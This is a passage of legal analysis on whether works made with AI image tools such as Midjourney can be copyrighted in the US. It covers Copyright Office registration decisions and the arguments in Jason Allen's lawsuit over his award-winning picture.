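A person who feeds her own drawing or text into an AI system has a stronger claim, because her expression may remain in the output. Kris Kashtanova, who wrote *Zarya*, drew a masklike face with roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture of a cyborg woman. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but limited the registration to the human drawing that is "clearly perceptible" in it. Copyright protects the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves, but not the realistic lips or the lighting.

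Ankit Sahni was less successful with *SURYAST*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023) recounts that he gave an AI painting app called RAGHAV his own photograph, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to imitate, and a number setting the strength of the style. The Office refused registration twice before Howell ruled, in June 2022 and April 2023. In its final refusal, on 11 December 2023, the Review Board quoted her twice on the human authorship requirement. It then applied the March 2023 guidance and found that RAGHAV, not Sahni, had determined the colors and where the sunset, clouds and building would go. The Board would almost certainly have reached the same result without the ruling.

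The U.S. Copyright Office later wrote that the two cases differed because Sahni's photograph, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, was not clearly visible in the output. That is debatable, since Sahni had pointed to the building's contours and the large sky, and the Board accepted that the app was built to keep a photograph's "content". The applicants' claims explain the outcomes better. Kashtanova disclaimed everything the machine had added, while Sahni claimed to be the author of the whole picture. Sahni also made the same kind of mistake as Thaler, by first telling the Office that RAGHAV's contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" of his own and only later calling the app an assistive tool.

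### Editing and arranging

People can also get copyright by changing or arranging what the system produces. The Office repeated this from its guidance and added an example of how an artist might do it with AI. Midjourney lets users select part of a picture and regenerate only that part with a new prompt, a technique called inpainting. In Midjourney's demonstration, a user turns a meadow trail into a stream. The Office wrote that such tools, "unlike prompts alone", can let a user control where individual elements go, and that the result is copyrightable if the choices are original enough.

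*A Single Piece of American Cheese* appears to be a work of this kind. Edward Lee, a copyright scholar, describes its registration in *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Kent Keirsey generated a picture for the company Invoke and edited many parts of it by inpainting, and the company recorded the process on video. The Office registered the work for the selection and arrangement of its elements. The video probably helped because it showed choices that an examiner could not have seen in the finished picture.

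This kind of protection is thin. When a user marks a patch of meadow and asks for a stream, she decides where the stream goes, but the system draws it. Copying the whole picture could infringe her copyright, but copying only the stream would not.

### Had the Office changed its mind?

Lee argues that the Office's position had evolved since March 2023. He counts four uses of the phrase "traditional elements of authorship" in the guidance, where it was part of the test for a human author. He counts one in the 2025 report, in a quotation from the Register's 1965 annual report. Lee had criticized the phrase as having no basis in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or Supreme Court precedent. He has filed a brief supporting Jason Allen.

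His count is correct, but it proves less than he suggests. Right after quoting the 1965 test, the Office wrote that "the same analysis applies" to AI. In its newer wording, the Office asks who controlled the "expressive elements", which leads to the same answer on prompts, as Lee acknowledges. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* calls the report "broadly consistent" with the guidance.

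Lee is more persuasive about inpainting. The guidance already allowed claims based on arrangement and modification, but it gave artists little idea of how to make such a claim with an AI tool. A user can now base a claim partly on prompts if they target particular parts of a picture. The Office relied for this on Midjourney's instructions and the ordinary standard of originality in *Feist*, not on Howell's ruling.

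Registrations have also risen steeply. By the time of the *SURYAST* decision in 2023, the Office had registered about 100 works containing disclaimed AI material. In April 2026, Perlmutter put the total at more than 6,000, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). The increase fits Lee's view that the Office has become more receptive, but it could equally mean that more people are applying and filling in the form correctly.

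### No new law, and no new guidance yet

The U.S. Copyright Office advised Congress against changing the law. Supporters of protecting AI output argued that protection would encourage more works. The Office answered that AI developers already had patents, copyrights and trade secrets, and that a flood of protected AI material could drive out human authors. Universal Music had estimated that there were 170 million AI-generated music tracks, which threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. But a patent on an AI model does not help an illustrator who sells pictures made with it. Xiyin Tang and other commenters addressed her case better by arguing that AI makes pictures so cheaply that their makers need less protection to recover the cost.

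Other commenters feared that creators would move to countries with stronger protection, and the Office replied that no clear difference in protection between countries had yet emerged. Some said protection would help disabled artists. The Office answered that the uses they described were assistive, like Travis's, and already qualified for protection.

The argument for more legal certainty was stronger. Microsoft and GitHub warned that doubts about ownership would undermine the commercial value of works made with AI. Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, proposed a presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output, which would have given Thaler by statute much of what he wanted from the courts. The Office thought a statute could not make the rule much clearer, because each case depends on how someone made the work, and it expected courts to provide further guidance. Howell had not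 decided how much human input copyright requires, so artists would have to wait for another case to answer that.

The Office also planned to supplement its registration guidance and revise the *Compendium*, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). It had already written in August 2023 that it was updating the guidance. Neither document seems to have appeared. In February 2026, the announcements on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page included the report but no supplement, so applicants still appear to be using the March 2023 guidance.

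## Does the ruling decide Jason Allen's case?

Howell's ruling does not decide Jason Allen's case, because Allen claims that he is the author of his picture, while Thaler had named a machine as the author. Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and in September 2024 he sued the Copyright Office in the federal trial court in Colorado because it would not register the whole picture. The dispute is about how much control a user must have over an AI system to count as an author, a question Howell left open.

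### How Allen made the picture

*Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) gives the fullest account of how Allen made the image. He had imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing opera in a grand theater with a large round window. He described the scene to Midjourney, which returned four images after about a minute. He then checked which parts of his description had worked, reworded it to stress whatever was missing and tried again. He did this at least 624 times and estimates that it took about 114 hours, not counting the time he spent writing the prompts.

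Based on Allen's letters to the examiner, the U.S. Copyright Office says he also used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which makes four more images similar in style and composition to one the user has picked. Once he had an image he liked, he fixed flaws in Photoshop and used Gigapixel AI to increase its size and resolution. These edits barely changed the figures, poses, composition or lighting. The finished picture won an award at the Colorado State Fair.

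### The application

Allen applied for registration on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. But the picture had been in the national news, so the examiner knew about Midjourney and asked for the prompts. Allen described them only in general terms, such as subject, tone, colors, composition and period. He later argued that revealing them could be like "explaining a magic trick", which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

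The examiner thought Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image and offered to consider registering his part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application on 13 December 2022. It objected that the picture combined "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from Allen and Midjourney, according to Weintraub's *Award-Winning AI Art Not Copyrightable*. The Office refused again on 6 June 2023, and the Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September.

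The Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register Allen's image 18 days after Howell's ruling, but the ruling does not explain the refusal. The Office had already refused twice because Allen would not exclude the AI-generated part. The Board relied on the March 2023 guidance, cited the *Zarya* decision, and found that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the prompt that produced it.

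The Board was less encouraging than the examiner about Allen's own edits. It had too little information to decide whether the Photoshop changes were copyrightable, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Registration to Award-Winning Work Made with Midjourney* (2023). Allen could still file a new application, disclaim the AI-generated material and explain why his own changes qualified for copyright. In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that it "would have issued a certificate" if he had agreed to the disclaimer, but that offer was less firm by the time the Board ruled.

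### What Thaler's case contributes

Allen used Howell's ruling to distinguish his case from Thaler's. He agreed that Thaler deserved to lose, but he quoted Howell's phrase "absent any guiding human hand" and objected that the Office would deny copyright even to a person who does guide the machine. The quotation helps him only a little, because denying copyright to works made without human guidance does not imply that any amount of guidance is enough.

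Allen also complained that the Office's position leaves a "black hole" because no one owns the picture. Many works have no owner, including every novel whose copyright has expired, but the lack of ownership does harm Allen. He found an unauthorized copy for sale on Etsy, and a man in Australia put the entire picture into his own work, writing that "no theft has occurred" because Allen had never had any rights.

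Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William J. Martinez as the judge. Neither Howell's ruling nor the D.C. Circuit's opinion binds him, because Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit. Law360 also reports that in April 2025 Allen hired the lawyer who was representing Thaler. Allen's position on human authorship seems to have hardened after that. In the complaint he treated human authorship as a requirement for copyright, but in a footnote to his later motion he asserts that the Act "contains no such requirement".

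The U.S. Copyright Office responded to the footnote by citing the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler* opinion rather than Howell's, presumably because a trial judge's ruling adds little once an appeals court has affirmed it. The D.C. Circuit's opinion supports the Office's position that a work needs a human author, but the Office had to rely on other cases to argue that Allen's prompts did not make him an author.

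The administrative record may also hurt Allen's case, as it hurt Thaler's. In January 2025 Judge S. Kato Crews, then assigned to the case, moved it to the court's docket for reviewing agency decisions. Allen had objected that he needed discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties. Crews did not rule out discovery, but noted that such cases are "typically limited to the administrative record", according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

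This matters because Allen's complaint is more specific than the description he gave the examiner. The Office points out that he did not claim then to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or the background. Howell disregarded Thaler's new account because it contradicted what he had told the Office. Allen's new details mostly add to his earlier account, so he is in a better position than Thaler, but a judge who keeps strictly to the record could disregard them too.

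### The camera comparison

Allen asked for summary judgment on 25 August 2025. He relied heavily on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the photograph case, and on the low standard of creativity in *Feist*, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). He argued that, like the photographer, he had pictured a scene and used a machine to make it visible. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) quotes his view that courts should look for "the creative elements an author controlled" rather than for reasons to deny protection.

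The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using a machine does not prevent someone from being an author. But the photographer in *Sarony* had arranged the scene himself, and the Office saw nothing comparable in Allen's description of his prompts. It also cited *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a Tenth Circuit decision about digital models of cars. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that a photograph can have copyright to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions, such as those about pose, background and lighting. Martinez has to follow *Meshwerks*, but he does not have to follow either *Thaler* opinion. *Meshwerks* does not settle the case, because Allen says he made such decisions in words.

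In the complaint, Allen also compared himself to a film director who has to ask for take after take because the cameraman "either refuses to understand or is too incompetent". That is probably a fair description of working with an early version of Midjourney, but the comparison is risky for him because a cameraman who keeps departing from the director's instructions is making some of the choices himself.

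On *Feist*, Allen argued that the picture could not be called ordinary because it had "literally won a state art competition". The Office replied that it had never found the picture uncreative and does not judge artistic merit. It had refused registration because much of the creative expression came from Midjourney.

### Chance and the owl pitcher

Allen argued that copyright has long protected lucky accidents, such as a photographer's chance shot. He cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), an appeals court case about a news photograph of a father carrying his daughter. The Office answered that the court had said the case did not involve a fortunate moment. The court had also found that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them.

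According to the U.S. Copyright Office, randomness does not disqualify a picture from copyright, but it does show how much of the picture came from Midjourney. The clearest example in its brief is the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green glaze). The administrative record contains twelve images that Midjourney made from it. Each shows a green ceramic owl-shaped pitcher, so those features came from the prompt. But the pitchers differ in shape, shade of green and eye color, and those differences cannot have come from the prompt.

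Suppose the user picks one of the twelve pictures and a rival copies it. The rival has taken the idea of a green owl pitcher, which copyright doesn't protect, and a particular shape, shade and pair of eyes that the user never specified. Under the Office's approach, the user has no copyright in any of it.

The example is good, but it is less of a problem for Allen than for someone who types three words. A longer prompt settles more details, and Allen had refined his over hundreds of attempts. The Office replied with a longer prompt from the *Zarya* file, for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. Midjourney produced a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who did not look elderly. According to Midjourney's own instructions, asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

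Allen kept his prompts secret, so no one can run the same comparison on his picture. This is probably his biggest weakness on the facts. Kent Keirsey's company had a video of him editing *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, while Allen gave the Office little more than a list of topics. He had some reason to be wary, since the Office had not said what sort of prompt would satisfy it, and he called the request "somewhat of a trap". But without the prompts, a judge cannot tell whether he asked for the round window or Midjourney added it on its own.

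### Adopting the result

Allen also relied on the 1951 case about the engraver startled by thunder, *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, to argue that an artist can adopt a result he did not plan. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that the remark about thunder was dicta and concerned a slip of the engraver's own hand. It compared Allen to the builder in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The court in that case held that the builder was not an author of the drawings.

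The Office also pointed to a footnote in which Allen conceded that picking a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. The example was unfortunate for him because picking one image from a set of four is the part of his process most like collecting shells.

### The 624 prompts

Allen argued that his 624 prompts showed intention as well as effort, because he kept going until the output matched the picture in his mind. The Office repeated its view that effort does not count, and argued that needing hundreds of attempts shows how little control each prompt gave him. It added that nothing in the record suggested his first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. The Office wrote that at each stage he could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again.

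That last statement goes too far. The U.S. Copyright Office itself said that the variations feature produced four new images that kept the style and composition of one Allen had chosen. His earlier choices could therefore affect later images, even if he could not change one dress and leave everything else the same.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of authorship, and it makes more sense to ask what the prompts determined. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes another legal fight, over the cartoon character Tung Tung Sahur, which someone created with seven prompts. If courts counted prompts, they would have to set a threshold somewhere between seven and Allen's 624, and an artist could reach it by typing more.

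### Did the Office invent its test?

In his motion, Allen accused the Office of turning the Register's 1965 "musings" into a legal requirement. He argued that no court or statute had adopted the test of who conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". He also wrote that courts had never denied photographers copyright for lack of "sufficient control". Abbott soon repeated this argument in Thaler's petition to the Supreme Court.

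Edward Lee filed a brief in support of Allen on 3 September 2025. Lee told the court that it was the first federal court to review the Office's test for works that people make with prompts. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he argued that the Office's refusal conflicted with the Copyright Act and Supreme Court precedent, and that copyright has always made room for new ways to create.

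The U.S. Copyright Office replied that the Register had only restated an old rule "in accessible terms". It cited the sculpture case, *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, in which the Supreme Court described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Office concluded that an author must both conceive and execute the expressive parts of a work.

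In 1965, the Register of Copyrights asked whether a machine "conceived and executed" the elements of authorship. Allen reads this to mean that a work loses protection only if the machine did both, so a person who conceived the picture would still be its author. The Copyright Office reads it to mean that the person must do both. The Register distinguished between computers that assist and computers that do everything, but did not say what happens when a person conceives a picture and a machine executes it.

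The sculpture case gives the Office stronger support because it is a Supreme Court decision. But denying authorship to the nonprofit that had the idea still left a human author, the sculptor, so the Court did not have to consider a work whose maker could not be an author.

### The disclaimer

The Office could win without any general ruling on prompts. It refused the application because Allen claimed the whole picture and would not disclaim the Midjourney image. The Copyright Act lets the Register ask applicants for information about a copyright's existence or ownership, and as early as 1909 the Office's forms asked applicants to identify their new material. Someone who publishes an old novel with a new introduction and illustrations has to exclude the novel from her claim. The Office wanted only a similar brief statement from Allen. It cited *Ashton v. U.S. Copyright Office* (2018), in which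 a judge upheld a refusal because the applicant would not drop a claim to text that copyright did not protect.

To rule for the Office on this ground, Martinez would still have to find that Midjourney supplied more than a de minimis part of the picture, because Allen would have nothing to disclaim if he were the author of all of it. Such a finding about one picture would be much narrower than a ruling that prompts can never make someone an author. Allen comes close to conceding that Midjourney supplied that much, since he argued in his motion that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. The Office says he mentioned the disclaimer requirement only once in the motion, and it asked the judge to treat his failure to address the requirement as a concession.

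Allen refused to disclaim the Midjourney image because that would leave it free for anyone to use. But a registration limited to his Photoshop edits might still have given him a claim against a seller who copied the finished picture, since the seller would have copied those edits too. The registration's value would have depended on how substantial the edits were.

### How much should the court defer?

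In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves and stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. Allen cited the decision and asked the court to give the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal "some weight" but to review the law and the facts afresh. The Office accepts that judges interpret the Copyright Act independently, but argues that the judge should overturn its application of a settled rule to one picture only if the result was unreasonable or lacked substantial evidence.

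Each side describes the case to suit its standard. Allen's motion presents "the legal issue alone", namely whether a work made by human creativity with AI as a tool can be copyrighted. Much of the Office's brief is about how Midjourney works.

What makes someone an author is a question of law. The Office cites older cases in which courts deferred to the Register even on the law, but those cases are hard to rely on after *Loper Bright*. How much Midjourney contributed to this picture is a question of fact, and Allen has little evidence in the record on it and a demanding standard to meet. His best chance is therefore to persuade Martinez that the Office used the wrong legal test. Thaler's case offers little guidance on this because both sides agreed on the key facts.

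Allen could also have sued the Etsy seller for infringement, since the Act lets an applicant sue after a refusal. Some courts have decided for themselves in such suits whether a work has copyright.

### What a decision could settle

The briefing is complete, and in *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision seems to have been reported since.

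Even if Allen wins, he may not get his certificate straight away. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that a court reviewing its decision cannot order it to register a work and can only send the application back for it to reconsider. The Office might then refuse again for a different reason, such as a lack of evidence about what Allen's prompts contained.

A win for the Office might also mean little for today's artists. In a footnote, the Office wrote that the case "does not concern newer generation AI models" from early 2025 onward, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen used Midjourney's second version. Artists can now tell a system to make one dress red and leave the rest of the image alone, a kind of control that Allen lacked.
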